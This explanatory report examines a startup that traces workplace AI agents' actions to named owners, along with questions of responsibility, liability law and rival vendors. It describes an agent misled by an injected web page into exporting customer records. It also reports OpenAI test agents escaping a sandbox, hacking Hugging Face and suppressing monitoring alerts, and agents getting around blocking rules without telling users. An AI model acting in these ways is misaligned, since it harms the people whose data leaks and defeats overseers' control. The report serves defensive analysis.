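The result should include how many people the platform named correctly, how many it named wrongly and how often it gave no name. Two products could each name the right person in 45 of 50 cases, or 90% of the time. If one gave no name in the other five cases, the security team would have some extra work. If the other product named the wrong person in those five, five employees might face questions about something they had no part in.

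"The person responsible" also needs a definition. It could mean the agent's owner, the employee who gave it the task or whoever wrote the faked page. Dante's staff wrote or commissioned the pages in the experiment, but a real attacker would be a stranger who isn't listed in any company registry. The platform can at best identify the page and the employee whose agent read it. That is still useful, as long as the company doesn't assume that the employee is to blame.

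### What tracing adds after an injection

Suppose the supplier's website did contain an instruction to export the customer records, and Maya's agent followed it. A good trace would show the investigator Maya's request for a page about the supplier, the text of the website and the export that followed. Otherwise, the investigator would have only a log line with Maya's name and Maya's denial. The trace might let the investigator settle in an hour a question that would otherwise take weeks, and it would give Maya evidence that she never asked for the records.

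The trace has to include the text of the page as the agent received it. The attacker may later change or remove the page, and a site can show different text to different visitors. An investigator who has only the address may open it and find no sign of the attack.

A trace can also help prevent the next incident. Once the investigator knows which page caused the export, she can block the site and search the other agents' traces for the page's address to see whether any of them also followed its instructions. This is a strong reason to keep every agent's traces in one place, as Dante says its platform does.

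But tracing can't undo the first export. The company can cancel a meeting that an agent booked by mistake, and may recover a payment if it acts quickly, but it can't take back 4,200 customers' addresses once a stranger has them. Tracing also does little to deter the attacker. An employee may be more careful if she knows that the company records her agent's actions, but someone who writes a hostile page from another country has little to fear from the oven maker's registry.

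Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to delegate a limited task to an agent, see what it did, intervene while it is running and contest the result afterwards. Dante's experiment, as Dina describes it, is about seeing what the agents did, which would also help anyone contesting the result. Dina doesn't report that the platform stopped any of the agents, and it pieced together their actions only afterwards.

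Chaturvedi writes that Dante compares agents' activity with their intended tasks to help security teams spot risky behaviour and enforce policies. This could catch Maya's export, because researching a thermostat supplier rarely requires exporting every customer's phone number. But Dante could prevent the export only if it finished the comparison before the database received the request, and Chaturvedi doesn't say whether it would.

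### Defences that act earlier, and their costs

The most dependable defence is to give the agent less access. If Maya's agent can't export customer records, no web page can make it do so. This restriction would barely inconvenience Maya, because she needs the customer database only a few times a year and could run those exports herself. But an agent whose job is to contact customers about faulty parts would be useless without their details.

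The company could instead divide the work between two agents, one that reads websites without access to internal systems and another that uses the database without opening the web. The first agent would still have to pass its findings to the second, and a hostile instruction might be included in them. The company could reduce this risk by limiting the findings to a few fixed fields, such as the supplier's address and delivery times, but it would lose anything interesting that doesn't fit.

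Human confirmation works best when the request is obviously strange. If Maya were waiting for a page about thermostats and a message asked her to approve exporting 4,200 customer records, she would probably refuse. The software that checks the tool call should write the message and state which table and how many rows would be exported, because a misled agent might describe the export as "gathering background information".

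Confirmation is less useful when the request looks reasonable. A programmer might well approve a $3 licence, and Mascellino notes that the same fake documentation site also tried to scam human developers. People also tire of being asked, as NIST warns. If the software offers an option to stop asking, an employee who chooses it after a harmless request won't get a chance to refuse a dangerous one later.

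Checking against a trusted reference takes less work, where one exists. Zscaler's DeBank result suggests that a company could give its agents the real addresses of its banks and regular suppliers, and have them check any approval against its own system instead of a web page. The approval check would directly address forged permission if separate software made it. But somebody would have to keep the list of addresses up to date, and it wouldn't help with a new supplier, which is when Maya would want an agent to do the research.

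The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that securing agents can make them harder to use. If the restrictions are too tight, employees may return to the unregistered agents that the company was trying to find. A sensible compromise would be to let agents read and summarise freely, but require a separate check before they send data outside the company, spend money or delete anything. The oven maker would still need traces of whatever got past the check, including harmful actions that nobody had thought to list.

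## Does a named owner settle who is responsible?

Dante says its platform traced the misled agents' actions to a responsible person. A company asking who is responsible might want to know whom to call, who caused the action, who deserves blame or who is legally liable. An owner's name in a registry directly identifies only the person to call.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose the investigator at the oven maker learns that the head of customer service approved the export of 4,200 customer records. The approval message on his screen was a request to let an agent "collect complaints about thermostats" and didn't mention the number of records. An IT manager had known for a month that approval messages left out such details, but hadn't fixed them.

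| Meaning of "responsible" | Party in this case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The person to call | Maya | The registry lists her as the agent's owner |
| The person who caused the action | The head of customer service | The export would have failed without his approval |
| The person who deserves blame | The IT manager | He knew about the fault and could have fixed it |
| The party liable in law | The oven maker | It held the customers' data, and everyone involved was doing its work |

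Cause is the broadest of these ideas. Maya's request, the helper's tool call and the training of the model also contributed to the export. A person is to blame only if they contributed, knew or should have known better, and could have acted differently. Liability depends on statutes and contracts, so a company can be liable even if its managers are not to blame.

The answers change with the facts. If hostile text on the supplier's website had prompted the export, whoever wrote the text would be a cause of the export and the person most to blame. If Maya had asked the agent to download every customer's details, she would have caused the export and deserved the blame. But in every version she would be the person to call, because the company wrote down her name beforehand. The company can't know the other three answers in advance, and needs a trace of the agent's actions to work them out.

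### What a named owner adds

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. So many people contribute to a system that each can plausibly blame someone else. Workplace agents have this problem too. In a report on AI safety priorities by more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say responsibility for managing agents' risks is spread across developers, the companies that deploy agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects. After the export, the model's developer might blame the company that built the agent software, which might blame the oven maker's permissions.

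A named owner can't pass the question on like this. Maya may not know why her agent exported the records, but it is her job to help find out. She also has a reason to watch the agent, since she expects questions if it misbehaves. She can decide more quickly than a security analyst whether to stop it, because the analyst would first have to find out what it was for and who depended on it.

These benefits depend on what employees think will happen to owners. Maya has little reason to refuse to own an agent if that means taking the first phone call, but good reason to refuse, or to keep quiet about the agent, if it means facing discipline for whatever the agent does. A company that punishes owners too readily may end up with more unregistered agents.

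### The moral crumple zone

Naming an owner can also direct blame at the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operators of automated systems to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made mistakes, but the plant's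 managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and they misunderstood what was happening. American news reports focused on the pilots, but Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them on other planes of the same model.

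Elish traces part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. They treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed by that standard. Software that alerts an agent's owner creates a similar risk. The vendor can show that the alert went out on time, even if the owner could do nothing useful with it.

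Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses while its display showed the technician that the dose hadn't been delivered. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the error, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer.

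The registry would give Maya's name in seconds, while an investigator might need days to reconstruct what the agent did. Her managers might blame her before that reconstruction was ready. A company can reduce this risk by calling her the "contact" in its first incident report and leaving the cause blank.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so they don't show how often operators get unfair blame. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, particularly in America, not legal liability. But perceptions matter inside a company, where a manager can discipline an employee without proving anything in court.

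### An owner with forty agents

The log shows the approval at 14:06:51 and the export at 14:07:32, so Maya had 41 seconds to intervene. The Air France pilots had four minutes and twenty seconds between the sensors freezing and the crash. They were also trained for emergencies and sitting at the controls, whereas Maya was doing something else and didn't know the helper existed.

An owner with many agents is in a worse position. Suppose the head of the warranty team owns 40, and each makes 300 tool calls a day. That comes to 12,000 calls, or one every 2.4 seconds of an eight-hour day. She can't watch them all, so she relies on alerts. If the alerts have the same 1.2% false alarm rate as the checking layer Aegis, and she spends two minutes on each, they will take up more than half her day:

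```
40 agents x 300 calls          = 12,000 calls a day
12,000 calls x 1.2%            = 144 false alarms
144 false alarms x 2 minutes   = 288 minutes, or 4.8 hours
```

She has other work, so she would probably start dismissing alerts unread. If one later turned out to be real, the record would show that she had received a warning and ignored it. She would look careless, although the company had given her a task that nobody could do well.

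An owner may not receive some alerts because the agent can block them. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An agent that sorts warranty claims probably has less opportunity to do this, but if it did block a warning, it would be unfair to hold its owner responsible for missing it.

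The best reply to Elish's objection is that an owner needs information, time and the power to stop the agent. She needs a plain description of the action, such as "send 4,200 customers' addresses to a new recipient". The checking software can give her time by holding any hard-to-reverse action until she answers. She should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. If the company withholds any of these, the blame should move to whoever made that decision. So the IT manager, not Maya, deserves the blame for an approval message that left out the number of records.

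An owner also needs a manageable number of agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a February paper from Google DeepMind, borrows the idea of "span of control" from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. For agents, it means the number a person can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. Research cited in the paper suggests that this number varies with the goal and the field, and the paper recommends closer, more expensive oversight for critical tasks. A company might therefore let one person own fifty agents that only summarise documents, but no more than three that pay suppliers. Its registry of owners would make such a cap easy to enforce.

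This doesn't fully answer the objection, because even a well-equipped owner loses concentration. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally decreases as automation increases, and their skills decline when they rarely use them. The oven maker could test its owners' attention by occasionally sending them a fake request they should refuse. If most of them approved it, the company should block such actions outright instead of relying on owners to catch them.

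### Long chains of delegation

Responsibility becomes harder to assign when agents pass work to other agents. In Maya's case, a question about a supplier became a search for complaints and then an export of the whole customer table. Each step was related to the one before, but Maya would never have agreed to the last. Tomašev and colleagues explain this drift with another idea from management research, the "zone of indifference", which is the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. The zone is broad for current AI systems because a model generally complies unless a request clearly breaks one of its rules. In a long chain, each agent can then act as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor", and a small misunderstanding near the start may become a harmful action at the end.

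They call the result an accountability vacuum. Maya didn't ask for the export, and no person chose the steps between her question and the helper's request. If the company listed her as the helper's owner, it would know whom to call, but she still wouldn't have made the decision.

The paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept liability for what happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority.

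An agent has no money to pay damages, so taking on liability makes sense only if a company or an insurer backs it. This could work between businesses. If Maya's research agent hires another firm's agent to check the supplier's accounts, that firm could promise by contract to pay for any harm that its agent, or any helper its agent starts, causes during the job. The oven maker could then seek damages from that one firm without tracing the rest of the chain. Maya's own helper has no separate company backing it, so it would have to stop and ask.

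Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for deleting a database or emailing someone outside the company than for drafting an email, because the first two are hard to undo. By that standard, the helper could search for complaints freely but would need Maya's permission before sending customer records outside the company. A firebreak at every handover would be safer in theory, but it would overwhelm Maya with requests.

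Someone or something also has to decide when a request needs a firebreak. The paper proposes that agents recognise when a request that looks safe is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a person. That would be useful, but it relies on the model's judgement of its own authority, which Surapani and colleagues distrust. Separate software with a fixed list of irreversible actions would miss some unusual dangers but would probably be more dependable for familiar ones.

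### When an employer answers for its staff and their tools

In the United States and Britain, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Researching suppliers is Maya's job, so if she carelessly let an agent expose customers' data while doing it, her employer would probably be liable. A rule against unregistered agents might not change that, because an employee can break a company's rules about how to work while still doing the company's work. The employer would have a better defence if she had used the agent to steal the data for her own business.

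An agent isn't an employee, so courts can't simply treat its mistakes as those of a careless worker. They would look for a person or company that failed to take proper care. The employer might have failed by letting purchasing staff export data without limit, or by using an approval message that hid the number of records. The employer could be liable for these failures even if Maya had done everything right.

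Naming Maya as the owner doesn't transfer the company's liability to her. The registry is an internal arrangement, and the customers whose addresses leaked never agreed to it. The entry might still be useful as evidence. The company could cite it to help show that it had taken oversight seriously, and a customer could cite it to help show that the company had assigned someone to watch the agent and then ignored her warnings.

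### California's rule on autonomous AI

One of those customers might sue in California, where everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the summary of existing law in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The oven maker might argue that it took ordinary care and that the agent exported the records on its own. AB 316, a state law the governor approved in October 2025, rules out the second argument. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

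AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing as a defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still use other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The oven maker could try to show that the customer's address had leaked from somewhere else, or that nobody could have expected a supplier's website to lead to an export. The second argument would be difficult in late 2026, when developers publish how often their models fail against this kind of attack.

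It could also argue that others share the fault. Suppose a court assigned 60% to the oven maker, 30% to the firm that built the agent software and 10% to Maya. As Maya's employer, the oven maker would normally be liable for her share too, bringing its total to 70%.

AB 316 doesn't specify how to divide the fault. It also applies to Maya because she used the agent, so she couldn't escape a lawsuit by blaming the software either. A customer would probably sue the company, which has more money. The California Federation of Labor Unions supported the bill, according to the committee's analysis, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology industry group TechNet opposed it.

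### The EU's rules on human oversight

European law will require some companies to do more than name an owner. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The legal duty stays with the company, and the requirement to equip the overseer comes close to the reply to Elish.

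The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to assume an organisational chart is enough. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what they may decide, what should trigger an intervention, where to escalate a problem and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. The earlier registry entry for Maya's agent would fall short because it names her and a successor but includes no trigger or escalation route.

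Article 26 also obliges these companies to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious enough risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection rules, provide otherwise. If the text of employees' instructions formed part of a high-risk system's automatic logs, the oven maker would probably have to keep it longer than the suggested 60 days.

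None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by EU product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. The rules will probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that researches thermostat suppliers.

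Companies that already use such an agent may have longer. The regulation exempts most systems in use before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Vendors often replace the model behind an agent, so the exemption may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change. The European Commission has to publish guidelines on applying Article 26, which may help companies decide what oversight is adequate.

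### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in

The most prominent legal case about an agent's actions in 2026 is against a developer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Boone reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The break-in happened during research on experimental models, so it is poor evidence of how agents behave in an ordinary office.

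California sued on 16 November, naming two OpenAI entities and up to 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants the state may identify later. The complaint doesn't name an engineer who was running the test. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead blames company decisions. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, because the state accuses the organisation that chose the test conditions rather than the person running the test.

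Bonta also denies that the incident was a case of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability matters because AB 316 still lets defendants dispute it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that it admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

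California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. Individuals can also be defendants in such cases. Smalley notes that Florida's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, claiming that the company had knowingly released a harmful product.

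A registry of owners would have done little to stop the break-in. An owner's name would have been useful once somebody noticed the problem, but OpenAI, which developed the agents, hadn't noticed it. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

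## How does Dante compare with its competitors?

Dante is one of many startups that raised money in 2026 to secure AI agents. Some rivals have several times as much money, and at least one also promises to show who owns each agent.

Zenity (2026) and Tenet Security announced their own funding rounds, as did Straiker's founders, Shah and Kurupati (2026), in *Straiker Raises $64M Series A to Secure the Agentic Workforce*. Press reports cover the others: Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior*, SiliconANGLE's *AI agent security startup Trent AI launches with $13M in funding* (2026), Nordqvist's *Rein Security raises $25 million to protect enterprise AI agents* (2026), Globes' *Neo Security raises $100m to secure AI agents* (2026) and Faisal's *Mint Security Launches With $35 Million* (2026).

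| Company | Date in 2026 | Amount | Stage | Lead investor | Main function | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet | 17 June | $6 million | Seed | The Westly Group and MizMaa Ventures | Predict risky actions and stop them | Tenet Security |
| Capsule | 15 April | $7 million | Seed | Lama Partners and Forgepoint Capital International | Block unsafe actions | Help Net Security |
| Dante | 24 November | $10 million | Seed | NFX | Trace actions and name an owner | Dina |
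| Trent AI | 7 April | $13 million | Seed | LocalGlobe and Cambridge Innovation Capital | Find security flaws and excess access | SiliconANGLE |
| Rein | 8 October | $25 million | Series A | Glilot Capital and Sienna Venture Capital | Monitor and control running agents | Nordqvist |
| Mint | 1 December | $35 million | Seed and Series A | Accel and Dell Technologies Capital (Series A) | Find agents and block risky actions | Faisal |
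| Straiker | 29 June | $64 million | Series A | Marathon Management Partners | Find, test and protect agents | Shah and Kurupati |
| Neo | 20 July | $100 million | Seed and Series A | Andreessen Horowitz and Bessemer Venture Partners | List agent software and enforce rules on it | Globes |
| Zenity | 3 August | $125 million | Series C | Norwest | Allow, change or block actions | Zenity |

The summary at the top of Straiker's announcement names only Marathon as the leader of its funding round, but the text lists three more investors as leaders. *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents* (Dina, 2026) also names only Marathon.

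### What the size of a round indicates

A seed round usually pays for building a product and finding the first customers. A Series A pays for expansion, and a Series C typically goes to a company with several years of sales. Dante's round is therefore best compared with those of Tenet, Capsule and Trent AI. The four rounds average $9 million, so Dante's $10 million is ordinary for its stage.

Two of the larger totals, Mint's and Neo's, combine a seed round and a Series A. According to Faisal, $27 million of Mint's $35 million was a Series A, which leaves $8 million for its seed round, less than Dante raised. Faisal writes for a small technology site and is the only source for that split, though Stanciuc confirms the total. Gerut (2026) reports Neo's $100 million total in *Neo raises $100 million to hunt the zombie AI agents* but doesn't give the split. Rein has raised $35 million in total,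 so it had raised $10 million before its $25 million Series A, the same amount as Dante has now.

Seed rounds can be much larger than Dante's $10 million. Bloom Security, which deals with agents on employees' devices, raised $20 million in seed funding (Adebayo, 2026, *Bloom Security lands $20 million seed*), and NeuralTrust raised the same amount (Dina, 2026, *NeuralTrust raises $20M to secure enterprise AI agents*). In a neighbouring field, Ent Security raised $100 million to prevent attacks on employees' devices, in what Dina (2026) also calls a seed round in *Ent Security raises $100M to bring prevention back to cyber*. Pretxt launched a week before Dante with $5 million (Wheatley, 2026, *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer*).

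The money mostly buys people and time. Suppose an employee costs $250,000 a year, including salary, benefits and equipment. Dante could then employ 20 people for two years. The same assumption gives these results for Mint, which has about 30 employees, and Zenity, which has more than 230:

```
Dante    $10 million / (20 people x $250,000)     = 2.0 years
Mint     $35 million / (30 people x $250,000)     = 4.7 years
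Zenity   $125 million / (230 people x $250,000)   = 2.2 years
```

Dante hasn't published its number of employees, so the 20 is assumed for illustration. The sums also leave out sales, earlier funding and other costs, such as computing. Still, they suggest that Zenity's round would support more than eleven times as many people as Dante's, though not necessarily for longer.

The number of employees matters because agents run in many different products. Zenity says it covers Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Enterprise, Gemini, several programming agents, and systems that customers build on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Each probably needs its own connection, which employees must repair when the vendor changes its software. A company of 20 would have to choose a few to support well, so a buyer should first check Dante's list of supported products.

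Sales would be better evidence of a good product than a large funding round, but the startups mostly report growth without giving sales figures. Nordqvist reports that Rein's revenue has grown eightfold since its launch in January 2026, which could mean growth from $50,000 to $400,000 or from $2 million to $16 million. Even high sales might only show that many companies are worried about their agents.

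### Five things the products do

Most of these companies claim several functions, often under overlapping names. The products are easier to compare by how each function might have changed the export of 4,200 customer records by Maya's agent.

| Function | Companies that emphasise it | Possible effect in Maya's case |
|---|---|---|
| Find agents | Straiker, Neo, Mint, Dante | The company learns about the agent before the export |
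| Limit permissions | Arcade, Trent AI, CrowdStrike | The agent can't export customer records |
| Block actions as they happen | Zenity, Rein, Capsule, Mint | The software stops the export request |
| Predict actions before they run | Tenet | The software intervenes when an export looks likely |
| Trace and attribute actions | Dante, Mint, Neo | The investigator learns which agent made the export and whom to call |

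Trent AI's software looks for excess access before it causes harm. For example, it might report that an agent can open a sensitive database it doesn't need. The software consists of AI agents, some of which search for flaws while others rank them or suggest repairs. It suits agents that a company's own developers build, such as the one that sorts warranty claims, but would do less about an agent that Maya set up without telling anyone.

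Arcade controls which actions agents may take, on whose behalf and in which systems, according to Mintz, the law firm that represented the lead investor in Arcade's $60 million Series A. This approach resembles the delegated tokens that name both Maya and her agent. A company using Arcade still has to decide what each agent needs.

Products that block bad actions need a way to recognise them. Rein runs a small program beside each agent and builds a profile of its normal behaviour, as Wheatley (2026) explains in *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*. Nick Warner, Neo's chief executive, told Gerut that this kind of method doesn't work on agents, because software that can reason has no normal behaviour to compare against.

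Warner is probably right about Maya's agent, which might research thermostats on Monday and shipping costs on Tuesday. But the warranty agent does the same job every morning, so a sudden request for payroll data would stand out. Rein's method should therefore work better for agents with narrow, repetitive jobs, which a company can often identify in advance.

Warner also argues against watching agents at a gateway, because current models can operate a computer directly and bypass it. Neo instead puts its software on the employee's device. That would help with an agent on Maya's work laptop, but an agent inside Salesforce doesn't run on the laptop, so a buyer with both kinds would need to know how Neo handles the second.

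Zenity claims its software judges an agent's intent and then allows, changes or blocks the action. Changing the action could be useful here, since the software might limit the export to the few customers who had complained about thermostats. But the software would have to infer what Maya wanted from a one-sentence request, and a wrong inference could leave out records she needed without warning.

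Tenet tries to act even earlier by simulating an agent's likely next steps before they reach real systems. Maya's helper started with a harmless-looking search of the database for complaints. If the simulation predicted an export of the whole table, Tenet could step in at that point and provide a trace showing why. But the agent might never have made the export, and Tenet gives no figure in its announcement for how often its predictions are wrong.

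Blocking doesn't make tracing unnecessary. In Mint's own research, which Faisal reports, about one in three agents tried to get around a basic security rule that had blocked them, and one in five of those attempts succeeded. Two-thirds of the agents that got around a rule never told the user. If each agent made one attempt, 1,000 blocked agents would produce these results:

```
1,000 blocked agents x 1/3   = 333 try to get around the rule
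333 attempts x 1/5           =  67 succeed
67 successes x 2/3           =  44 don't tell the user
```

Mint sells protection against this, and the numbers would depend heavily on the agents and rules it tested. But if they are roughly right, a company that only counts blocked actions will miss cases where the agent succeeded on a second attempt. To catch those, it needs a record of what the agent did after it was blocked.

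### Dante's emphasis on ownership

Mint Security says on its product page that its product shows "who owns it, what it connects to, what it can access" for every agent, fully traces the agent's sessions and can stop risky behaviour. These features cover most of what Dina reports about Dante and add blocking, which neither Dina nor Orbach attributes to Dante.

Neo also overlaps with Dante. SiliconANGLE's *Neo Security bags $100M to build the secure control layer* (2026) lists "attribution" among Neo's functions, which could mean identifying the employee behind an action or only the program that performed it. SiliconANGLE's January report on WitnessAI also describes accountability as a focus of that company's product.

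Dante differs most clearly in its intended users. It lets employees and executives see their own agents, whereas the examples on Mint's page are alerts, policy settings and a daily list of risks to fix, which are mainly useful to a security team.

A rival could probably add a page for employees within a few months. It would have more trouble copying a reliable way to find an agent's owner when the evidence is poor, as with the warranty agent whose builder has left. Dante has published no results showing that it does this better than its rivals. For now, Dante's focus on ownership sets it apart more in its sales pitch than in its known abilities.

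Dante could succeed without replacing these products. A company that already uses Zenity to block agents' actions might buy Dante to find out whom to contact about those actions. But it would then pay for two products that watch the same agents, and Zenity could make Dante unnecessary by improving its own records of who owns each agent.

### Competition from Microsoft and Okta

Microsoft and Okta may be tougher competitors for Dante than other startups are. Okta, which owns Auth0, sells login systems that connect employees to software from many vendors. Microsoft runs logins through Entra and also supplies the email, documents and chat in which many agents work.

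Either company's system can hold Maya's name, department and manager, the applications she may open, and the date her account closes. Dante needs much of this information to choose an owner and to notice when that person leaves, so it would probably have to get it from one of these competitors. Microsoft also has an advantage because it already requires a human sponsor when an agent gets its identity, while Dante often has to work out the owner months later.

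Login data is less useful when an agent has no login of its own. Maya's agent signs in as her, and an agent that uses an API key may leave no record in Okta or Entra.

This gives Dante its best opportunity, especially at companies whose staff use agents from many sources. As an independent company, Dante has no agents of its own to favour, and it could combine Microsoft's list with evidence from laptops, expense claims and other vendors. If the oven maker's employees used only Microsoft's agents, it would make sense to try Microsoft's tools first.

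Established security companies are entering this market too. CrowdStrike, whose software already runs on many companies' laptops, has announced a product that gives an agent access when it needs it and removes it afterwards. Another CrowdStrike product inspects prompts for signs of manipulation and can have that access removed early. CrowdStrike warns that the announcement may include unreleased features, so buyers would need to ask which parts are available.

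Warner told Gerut that larger security companies will struggle to keep up because agents require a completely new design. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, but he also knows such companies well as a former chief operating officer of SentinelOne. A new design may well detect agents better, but a large company can add an adequate product to a customer's existing contract, and many customers will accept that to avoid installing something else.

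### Measurements to request from any vendor

The vendors' figures are hard to compare because each company chooses what to test and report. Mint claims to catch 99% of serious threats. Tenet reports blocking more than ten attempted attacks at one customer but doesn't estimate how many it missed. The oven maker would learn more by running the same test on every product it is considering, and on the agent list it already gets from Microsoft.

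Suppose a company hides 40 test agents of different kinds in its systems and has each perform five actions. Most of the actions follow the company's rules, but a few break them without causing damage.

| Measurement | How to calculate it | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents found | Agents found / 40 | The missed agents may all be of one kind, such as those using copied passwords |
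| Share of actions attributed correctly | Actions traced to the right person / 200 | The vendor may have left out actions by agents it didn't find |
| False alarms | Alarms about harmless actions / all harmless actions | Software that never raises an alarm gets a perfect score, so the company must also count missed violations |
| Time to identify the owner | Minutes from the alert until the right person confirms ownership | A good average can conceal a few cases that take days |

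The choice of denominator can change a result considerably. If a product finds 36 of the 40 agents, it can see 180 of the 200 actions. If it then attributes 171 correctly, the vendor could advertise 95% accuracy, but the company should record 85.5%:

```
171 / 180 = 95%
171 / 200 = 85.5%
```

Small differences between products may be due to chance. If a product found 36 of 40 agents, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%, so a rival that found 33 wouldn't necessarily be worse. The comparison with Microsoft's list may be more informative. If that list already contained 30 of the 40, the company could look at the six extra agents and decide whether finding agents like them was worth the price.

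False-alarm rates should be judged against a realistic workload. Mint says it sends fewer than 10% of routine actions for human review. The head of the warranty team, whose 40 agents together make 12,000 tool calls a day, could still receive almost 1,200 review requests a day if each call counted as an action.

The company should measure how long it takes to identify an agent's owner at night and on weekends, when the right person may not answer. Tenet says it found a runaway agent at one customer that had used tens of thousands of dollars of unnecessary model time in one weekend. If the bill were $30,000 over 48 hours, the agent would cost $625 an hour. Having its owner stop it after ten minutes instead of twelve hours would save about $7,400.
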